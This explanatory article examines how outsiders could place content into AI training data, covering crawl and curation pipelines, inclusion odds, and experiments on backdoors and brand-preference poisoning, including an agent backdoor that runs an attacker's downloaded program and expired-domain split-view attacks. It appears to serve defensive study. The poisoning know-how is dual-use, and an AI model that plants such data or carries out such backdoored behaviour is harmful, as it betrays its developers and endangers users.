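# How outsiders can place content into the training data of future AI models

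## How outside content reaches a training set

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. A developer collects trillions of words from the public web, code libraries, archives, paid writers and its own users, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Most of its writers have no connection with the developer. Anyone who can publish a web page, edit an encyclopedia or leave a comment can therefore write, deliberately or not, something that a future model may learn from.

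An outsider is anyone without authorised access to a developer's training systems, including a contractor who supplies data but does not control what happens to it afterwards. Planted content is material that someone puts in a source hoping or knowing that a model will train on it, whatever the motive. Data poisoning is planting content to change a model's behaviour against its developer's wishes. A poisoner may want a general change, such as a preference for one brand of car, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be an odd phrase that nobody would type by chance, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

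In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a very large literature on poisoning assumes an attacker can alter a training set and studies the resulting damage. They instead examined whether an attacker could get content into the set at all, and wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset up to that time. Three questions need separate answers: whether an outsider can place the content, whether it survives into the training set, and whether it changes the finished model.

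### From a web page to a corpus

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good results). Developers count text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

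Web pages are used mainly in pretraining. Commercial developers describe that process only in outline, so the clearest accounts come from open projects, above all *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. Suppose a beekeeper publishes an English article on wintering hives, and a few readers comment beneath it.

First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, visits the site. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs the best-known public crawl and releases a new archive about once a month for anyone to download. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. That release is still only a sample of the web. The link map that Common Crawl built from its June, July and August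 crawls has 119.7 million domains, more than three times as many as the August crawl captured. The beekeeper's page may appear in one month's archive and not the next, or the crawler may take a long time to reach it at all.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon use Common Crawl's web archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The article relays an investigation by The Atlantic, which accused Common Crawl of passing on paywalled journalism. Common Crawl calls several of the magazine's claims false and misleading.

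Large developers also run their own crawlers. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists GPTBot for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic, Amazonbot, Meta-ExternalAgent and ByteDance's Bytespider. Anyone can look up whether Common Crawl's archive holds a page. Site owners can see when a company's crawler visits, but only the company knows what it kept. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers comply.

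Each Common Crawl release is a snapshot, a dated copy of web pages that later edits to those pages do not change. Wikipedia publishes snapshots too. Other datasets, including several large image collections, are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents afresh. Carlini and colleagues observed that a page on such a list can change after the dataset's maker last looked at it.

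A crawler saves a page's underlying code, in which the article sits among menus, cookie notices and scripts, so an extraction program has to pick out the prose. The choice of program affects what survives, including whether the comments under the beekeeper's article stay attached to it. Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text alongside its raw files. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports extracting text from the raw files instead, because the ready-made version contains leftover menu text. The Olmo 3 team also extracted from the raw files, with a different tool.

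Simple rules then remove most of the collection. The Olmo 3 pipeline drops pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages with common spam phrases. It also drops every page that a language detector does not label as English, including well-written ones. The *MoganBert-TR* pipeline uses the same kind of check to keep Turkish pages.

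Deduplication comes next, because the web holds many copies of the same text. The Olmo 3 team first removed exact duplicates, then near-duplicates, such as one article on several sites with different headers. It kept the most recently crawled version from each group. Finally, it cut long passages that recur across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each, which removed 14% of the remaining text.

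| Point in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw records from 104 Common Crawl archives, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Distinct documents in the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

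About one in eighty raw records has a counterpart in the final mix, but that is not the chance that a given page is included. The raw records count a page again each time a crawl revisited it, and two thirds of the documents that passed the filters were exact copies of others. A distinct, readable English article probably has a much better chance than one in eighty, and a page of spam a much worse one.

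The last step before training is mixing, which means choosing how much of each kind of text to use. One small classifier scores every remaining web page for quality and another assigns it a topic, and the pages are sorted into 480 bins by score and topic. To set the proportions, the Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared their test results. The share of science, mathematics and software pages rose most. Within each topic, the team then repeated the better pages and left out the worst. One illustration in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% by quality and uses the top 5% seven times. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web text for the previous generation of these models came from a collection that simply kept the top 10% of deduplicated pages by quality score.

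The final Olmo 3 pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 trillion words, drawn from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. Common Crawl pages make up 76% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, academic PDFs 14%, GitHub code 7% and Wikipedia 0.04%.

### The other supplies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form that accompanies the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Both list the company's own crawler as well as Common Crawl, an open corpus.

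Both companies also obtain material that crawlers can't reach. OpenAI gets non-public archives and metadata through partnerships. Anthropic licenses text and images from rightsholders and has acquired physical texts. Neither company states in its form which training stages use this material, though archives of this kind suit pretraining if they are large enough. Pretraining also uses code, and Anthropic names datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, where the public uploads code and data.

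Developers use commissioned data mostly in post-training. OpenAI and its vendors hired experienced professionals to produce examples of office and expert work. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that workers on outside platforms choose between model answers and try to provoke bad ones. User conversations are another source. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their settings. Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions when the user has allowed it or has sent feedback, such as a thumbs-up. These records suit post-training well because they show real requests and sometimes what the user thought of the answer.

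Developers now use text written by other models in several stages of training. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others, to produce some of GPT-6 Astra's data. In Olmo 3, model-written text is concentrated in midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training, where it makes up more than half of a 100-billion-token mix. Outsiders can still influence this text, because some of it is based on public sources and can repeat their claims in new words. The Olmo 3 team had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the midtraining mix, and had another model write questions about Wikipedia passages, which make up a further 3%.

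Whether a source goes into pretraining or midtraining depends largely on its size. The Olmo 3 team saved small, valuable sources for midtraining because they would have had little influence in pretraining. The pretraining mix has about sixty times as many tokens as the midtraining mix, so a passage that appears once in each makes up a much larger share of the midtraining mix.

### Training and retrieval

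In early February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He had invented the contest and put himself first. He recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses the episode, and its title matches how many people would understand it, as a case of models learning a lie that a reporter had put on the web.

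They almost certainly had not learned it in training. A released model does not learn from new web pages as they appear. For Germain's article to reach a model through training, a developer would have had to collect the page, run it through curation, train on it, test the result and release a new version, all in a day. The usual interval is much longer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. The gap can be shorter for part of the data. OpenAI collected some of the data for GPT-6 Astra as late as 6 August 2026 and put the model on the European market on 3 September.

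The better explanation is retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while it answers. The system searches for the question, finds a page that seems to address it, and adds the page's text to the model's input along with the user's words. Germain had picked a subject on which his article had almost no competition. OpenAI uses separate crawlers, OAI-SearchBot for search results and GPTBot for training, and a site owner can admit one and refuse the other. If the owner admits both, a single visit may serve both purposes. The same false page can therefore appear in a chatbot's answers this week and in a training corpus next year, but its appearance in answers is no evidence that it will be in the corpus.

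The two also fade differently. On 25 February, a commenter on Schneier's post pasted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok still named Germain as the champion, but it added that the article was a deliberate fake and described the experiment. By then, both the hoax and reports about it were online. A model that had learned the false ranking in training would keep it until its developer trained the model further or replaced it.

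Even with web search off, an answer may not come from training data, because developers also put information in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 that describes events later than the model's training data, so that the model can confirm them when users ask. An answer is good evidence of training if the model gives it without search and under a known system prompt, and if it concerns something planted before the data cutoff that the model is unlikely to have learned elsewhere or guessed. Failure to reproduce planted content is weak evidence that it was left out of training, since models do not reproduce most of the text they were trained on.

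### The chance that planted content gets in

An outsider who cannot see a developer's pipeline can still estimate the odds. The inclusion probability is the chance that one attempt to plant content ends with that content in the final training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, write it as a product of three conditions:

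P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, given placed) × P(kept, given captured)

The first factor is the chance that the page accepts the outsider's text. The second is the chance that the crawler and extraction program capture the text. The third is the chance that it remains after filtering, deduplication and the rest of curation.

Suppose someone wants models to repeat a false claim about honey and tries to add it to 1,000 web pages. The claim goes up on 200 of them. The crawler and extractor capture it from 100 of those, and 10 copies remain in the training set after curation. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. Getting 50 copies into the set would take about 5,000 attempts. These numbers are invented and generous, while Graf and colleagues estimate a probability of about 0.13% for real web comments.

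The outsider directly controls none of the three factors. Site owners control the first, crawler operators and developers the second, and developers the third. A defence that lowers any one factor lowers the product, and if any factor is zero, no content gets through. Automated advertisements are an example of a zero factor. Graf and colleagues found that an advertiser can get text in front of people reading a page, but the advertisement's main content does not appear in the plain text that the crawl produces.

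How much each factor matters depends on the route. Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but the edit may not last until the next snapshot. For a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, placement and capture are easy, and the main obstacle is the developer's checks. The formula also gives an average, which can mislead when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If all 5,000 pages carry the same wording, one new spam rule could remove every copy, leaving none instead of the expected 50.

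### Who has a reason to try

Graf and colleagues distinguish two broad aims. An attacker may try to reach the model's users by getting it to repeat certain claims, stories or recommendations. Or the attacker may want to make the model itself less safe or less useful.

States have an interest in the first aim because a chatbot that repeats a government's version of a war spreads it to people who would never visit a state news site. Advertisers use the same method and often see nothing improper in it. Common Crawl tells businesses in a post titled "From SEO to AIO: Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data" that a presence in training data now matters as much as search rankings once did, and it offers a free guide to staying visible in its crawl. A firm that follows this advice by publishing accurate product pages is planting content but not poisoning the training data.

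Criminals could profit from a backdoor that makes a coding assistant leave a security hole in other people's software. Protesters, including artists and writers who object to unpaid use of their work, may want to spoil the data or make scraping more expensive. Researchers plant or simulate false content to learn which routes are open. Careful researchers keep it off live sites, as Graf and colleagues did when they inserted their test comments into saved copies of web pages.

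## How much planted content it takes to change a model

Researchers measure planted content either by the poison rate, which is the share of training tokens or documents that is poisoned, or by the number of poisoned documents. The difference matters because training sets keep growing. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, they have to plant more as the training set grows. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives no protection, and its extra sources may give the attacker more places to plant content.

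In the experiments that follow, researchers put poisoned text directly into the training data. Their results show how the text affects a model trained on it, but not how likely an outsider is to get such text into the data.

### Early estimates by share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned data. The models had about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned in most runs. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by post-training them on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers.

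The team tried four attacks, and three still had measurable effects after post-training. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and after post-training it still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones. Another backdoor made the model repeat its own input, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. A third attack used no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, for every user who asked. The fourth was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The trigger often made those models ramble, but they were no less safe than clean models.

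Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish backdoor, in tenfold steps, to 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at the lowest rate. Because every model had the same amount of training data, the share and number of poisoned tokens fell together, and the experiment could not show which mattered. The team described the amount an attacker could plant as a share of the corpus. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens for every trillion.

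In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) also measured planted content as a share of the training data. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread medical errors. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they reported that the vaccine version of the attack used one million tokens out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 articles, and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

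Another passage from their paper, quoted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, estimates that the same attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. Both the number of articles and the amount of training data are twenty times those in the original attack, so the estimate assumes that the planted share of the data has to stay the same. Even on that assumption, writing the articles would cost very little, and an attacker's main expense would be getting them into the training set.

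### A near-constant count

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

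The researchers used the gibberish backdoor from the earlier work. They measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and random characters score very high. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although this share fell more than twentyfold, the backdoor did not get weaker and, if anything, got stronger. In the curves Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the final increases were similar across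 all four model sizes.

These numbers are more consistent with the earlier ones than the two papers' framing suggests. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at one million poisoned tokens but not at 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, or roughly 170,000 and 420,000 tokens.

Model size and training data grew together in the main comparison. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have hidden a dilution effect from the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data test for this more directly because they change the amount of data without changing the model's size. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each, but those runs cover only a fourfold range of data.

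An experiment that used less compute tested a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on different mixes of clean and poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

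Fine-tuning gave a similar result over a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Varying the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

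The paper's title says "near-constant" because the count did rise a little. For the Llama experiments, the team fitted this formula, where S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

S stays fixed as long as the product 0.86^k × ln n does. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, multiplies ln n by 5/3, and adding only three or four poisoned examples to k offsets that. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas would fit the same points about as well, so this one is unreliable for datasets far outside the range they tested.

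Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 at a higher learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. Order mattered too, because when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate down to nearly zero. The developer controls the learning rate and the order of the data, and an outsider normally can't see either.

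Souly and colleagues did not show that the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. They tested the language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened it substantially but did not remove it. This was an easy test for the defender, since the clean examples trained directly against the behaviour the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to find the right examples by luck.

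The 250-document result may not apply to every model and every goal, although people often cite it as if it did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complicated behaviour in a frontier system. It notes that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than frontier models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, expresses much the same reservation. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting content into a training set at all, not the number of documents.

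### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behavior than producing gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out users' requests by writing terminal commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change that program at any time after the model's release.

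The poisoned documents were varied synthetic texts that linked the trigger to the command. The main runs used about 500,000 of them, which made up 0.1% of the tokens. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string of symbols that ordinary text never contains, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. An ordinary trigger is normal text that can appear in a user's own request, in this case a company's name inside a file path. The table gives the results after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three runs.

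| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 92.7%, is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair from the attacker's side, but 50.9% is the better figure for a single user making a single request, and it is still alarming.

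Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-try figure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks and wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries on prompts without the trigger.

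The team trained all three sizes on the same amount of text and poison, so the rise in success from row to row comes from model size. Success also varied widely by chance, from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters with the ordinary trigger. How the team wrote the documents mattered even more, since an alternative set at the same poison rate reached only 3.2% success in the largest model.

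Hu and colleagues also looked for the smallest amount of poison that would work, using the largest model and the rare trigger. The success rate with 32 tries was 0.8% when poison made up 0.01% of tokens, and 1.4% when it made up 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The difference is almost certainly noise, since the team trained only one model at each poison level. But the same tasks produced no successes without the trigger, so a faint trace of the backdoor probably survived.

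With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs across the three model sizes. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the documents in this experiment were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. Together, the 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used, and they had to teach the model an exact command that would survive three stages of post-training.

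### A brand preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues tried to plant a brand preference with no trigger, instead of a backdoor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short exchanges that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

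Before fine-tuning, poisoning had a strong effect on models of every size. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the planted brand 71.5% of the time, 19 percentage points more than a clean model of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data cut that gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model's gap fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4. The test used only 20 comparisons for each of three brand pairs, so a gap of two or three points may be little more than chance. When the planted text was plain prose, without question and answer labels, none of the effect remained in the largest model after fine-tuning.

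The base models in this experiment also help show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data, although Graf and colleagues do not discuss this. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. At ten times those rates, both were trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. In each pair, the shares differ tenfold but the effects are nearly the same. This supports the view that the number matters rather than the share, but as before, the model trained on more clean text was also the larger one.

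### Why the results differ

After post-training, the agent backdoor was stronger in larger models, but the brand preference was weaker. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, though, planted preferences did survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has changed one feature at a time between these set-ups, so any explanation of the different results is partly guesswork.

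Post-training is the most likely reason for much of the difference. A planted behaviour seems to fade when clean training teaches a conflicting one. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, removed the backdoor meant to produce compliance. Training on English answers removed the habit of switching to German. Normal post-training has no examples that begin with a strange string of symbols, so it doesn't correct the response to that string. Hu and colleagues suggest something similar for their agents, which learned to use tools from clean data that never contradicted the poisoned documents.

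Brand preferences fit this account less well. A question about two car makers resembles the questions in ordinary chat data, which may be why fine-tuning disturbed the preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. But fine-tuning should then have disturbed the preference planted in the earlier study too, and it did not. The results could differ because the two teams used different fine-tuning data, or because they used different amounts of poisoned data. The largest model in the newer study was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, compared with 100 million in the older one.

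The attacker's goal also affects how much poison is necessary. A gibberish backdoor is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise one string and output nonsense. Reproducing an exact command in the right circumstances is harder. Hu and colleagues did not test behaviours that require judgement, such as adding a subtle security flaw suited to whatever code the agent is editing, and they leave open whether such behaviours would last as well.

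For an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse at everything, the share is probably the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the data. A standard argument predicts that a is 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the best setting the error grows with the square of that distance, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the rise in perplexity to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues attribute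 this to rare examples that carry an unusual amount of information, and support the explanation with a simplified, exactly solvable model.

This law is consistent with backdoors needing a nearly constant number of planted documents. Adding clean text dilutes corrupted text because both teach the model the same language. But clean text doesn't teach the model how to respond to a rare trigger, so adding more of it doesn't dilute the backdoor, however large the corpus gets.

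Hu and colleagues' agent experiments could have tested whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters for a harder behaviour, because they put 50,000 planted documents into each of three training sets of different sizes. With the rare trigger, the 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model (poison rate 0.07%), 20.8% for the middle one (0.025%) and 0.8% for the largest (0.01%). Neither the number nor the share explains that pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the same set-up in the main experiment ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. There is good evidence that simple backdoors need a near-constant number of planted documents, but little evidence that this holds for other behaviours.

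### What this means for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens

OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for GPT-6 Astra in the public summary that EU law requires, and Anthropic reports the same for Claude Opus 5. Neither gives an exact figure, so this example assumes 15 trillion. The lowest rate at which the agent backdoor had any measurable effect was 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, 500,000 would have the same effect in the larger corpus, even though they would make up only one token in 30 million. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the attacker would need 150 times as many, or 75 million. The table shows the same calculation for other results.

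| Result | Poison in the experiment | Needed in 15 trillion tokens if the count matters | Needed if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents in 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | about 14,400 documents |
| More medical errors (Alber and colleagues) | 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens | 2,000 articles | 300,000 articles |
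| Agent backdoor, rare trigger, 1.4% success in 32 tries (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens | 2,500 documents | 375,000 documents |
| Agent backdoor, ordinary trigger, 92.7% success in 32 tries (Hu and colleagues) | about 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 documents | about 75 million documents |

These counts include only documents that reach the final training set, so an attacker would have to plant more. Graf and colleagues estimate that a web comment has a 0.13% chance of being included. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the set would take about 190,000 attempts, and getting 14,400 in would take about 11 million. One determined spammer could make 190,000 attempts, but 11 million would require a large campaign, which site owners and search engines would be more likely to notice.

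None of these experiments was close to frontier scale. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a thirtieth of the number the two companies report. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with every increase in size they tried. But they tried only three sizes, all below 5 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models many times larger. Their post-training was also brief, with only 200 tasks in the reinforcement learning stage.

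Hu and colleagues say that the effect of midtraining on poison is unknown. Poison in the midtraining data might do more damage because that mix is much smaller than the pretraining mix. Clean midtraining data might also gradually remove a backdoor planted during pretraining.

Only developers can test this at full scale, since nobody else trains models that large. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a developer plant harmless backdoors in a real training run, at several poison rates, and check at the end which ones still work.

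## Expired domains that datasets still point to

The experiments in the last section began with poison already in the training data. One of the cheapest ways for an outsider to put it there is to take over a web domain from which people already collect data. Domains are leased, so when the holder stops paying, anyone can register the name, and datasets that list pictures or pages on that domain still point to it.

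Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and a later downloader see different content at the same address. Their paper also describes an attack on Wikipedia's snapshots that requires control of a page for only a few minutes, whereas split-view poisoning requires the lasting control that a domain's new owner has.

### Datasets that contain no files

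Many image models learn from pictures paired with captions. Some of the largest open collections of such pairs come from LAION, a German nonprofit, which publishes only the images' web addresses and the accompanying text. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation downloaded the images, calculated how well each one matched its text, and then discarded them all. Anyone who wants to train on a LAION collection has to download the images again, and LAION suggests using a program called img2dataset.

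LAION-5B lists more than five billion image addresses instead of storing the pictures, partly because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini and colleagues also mention privacy and copyright as reasons for distributing datasets this way. LAION tells people who want their work removed that it stores no images and so has nothing to remove. CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, has the same form, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that every user must therefore scrape the web to obtain the images.

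Suppose the beekeeper from the first section once posted a photo of a hive, and a dataset lists the photo's address with the caption "wooden beehive in snow". The beekeeper retires and lets the domain lapse. A new owner can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get that picture with the beehive caption. The new owner can't change the caption or add entries to the list, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier still have the real photo. The new owner doesn't need to know when the next download will be, because the false picture can stay at the address until then.

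### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar offered it for sale, and left out names held by squatters, who buy up domains to resell. The last column of the table shows the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

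| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images that buys (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
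| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 107,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 650 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 59,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The first three rows are the parts of LAION-5B, and the last three are collections of celebrities' faces. Older datasets have lost more of their domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest domains lapsed in that time.

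At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of these datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, at about 0.15 cents each per year. For $1,000, the average would have risen to about half a cent, because a buyer would start with the domains that have the most images per dollar.

The same money buys domains that host far more images in the large datasets than in the old, small ones, even though the study's percentages make the small ones look the most exposed. In PubFig, for example, 0.01% is six pictures. This difference matters if the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it seems to for simple backdoors in text models.

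### Who would have received the false images

A takeover affects only later downloads, so the researchers needed to know whether anyone still downloaded the images on these lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests over a year, about 15 million a month. Their servers answered every request for an image with a "not found" error, so they poisoned no data.

Some of those requests came from ordinary crawlers and other visitors, so the team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for that dataset. For CC3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64.

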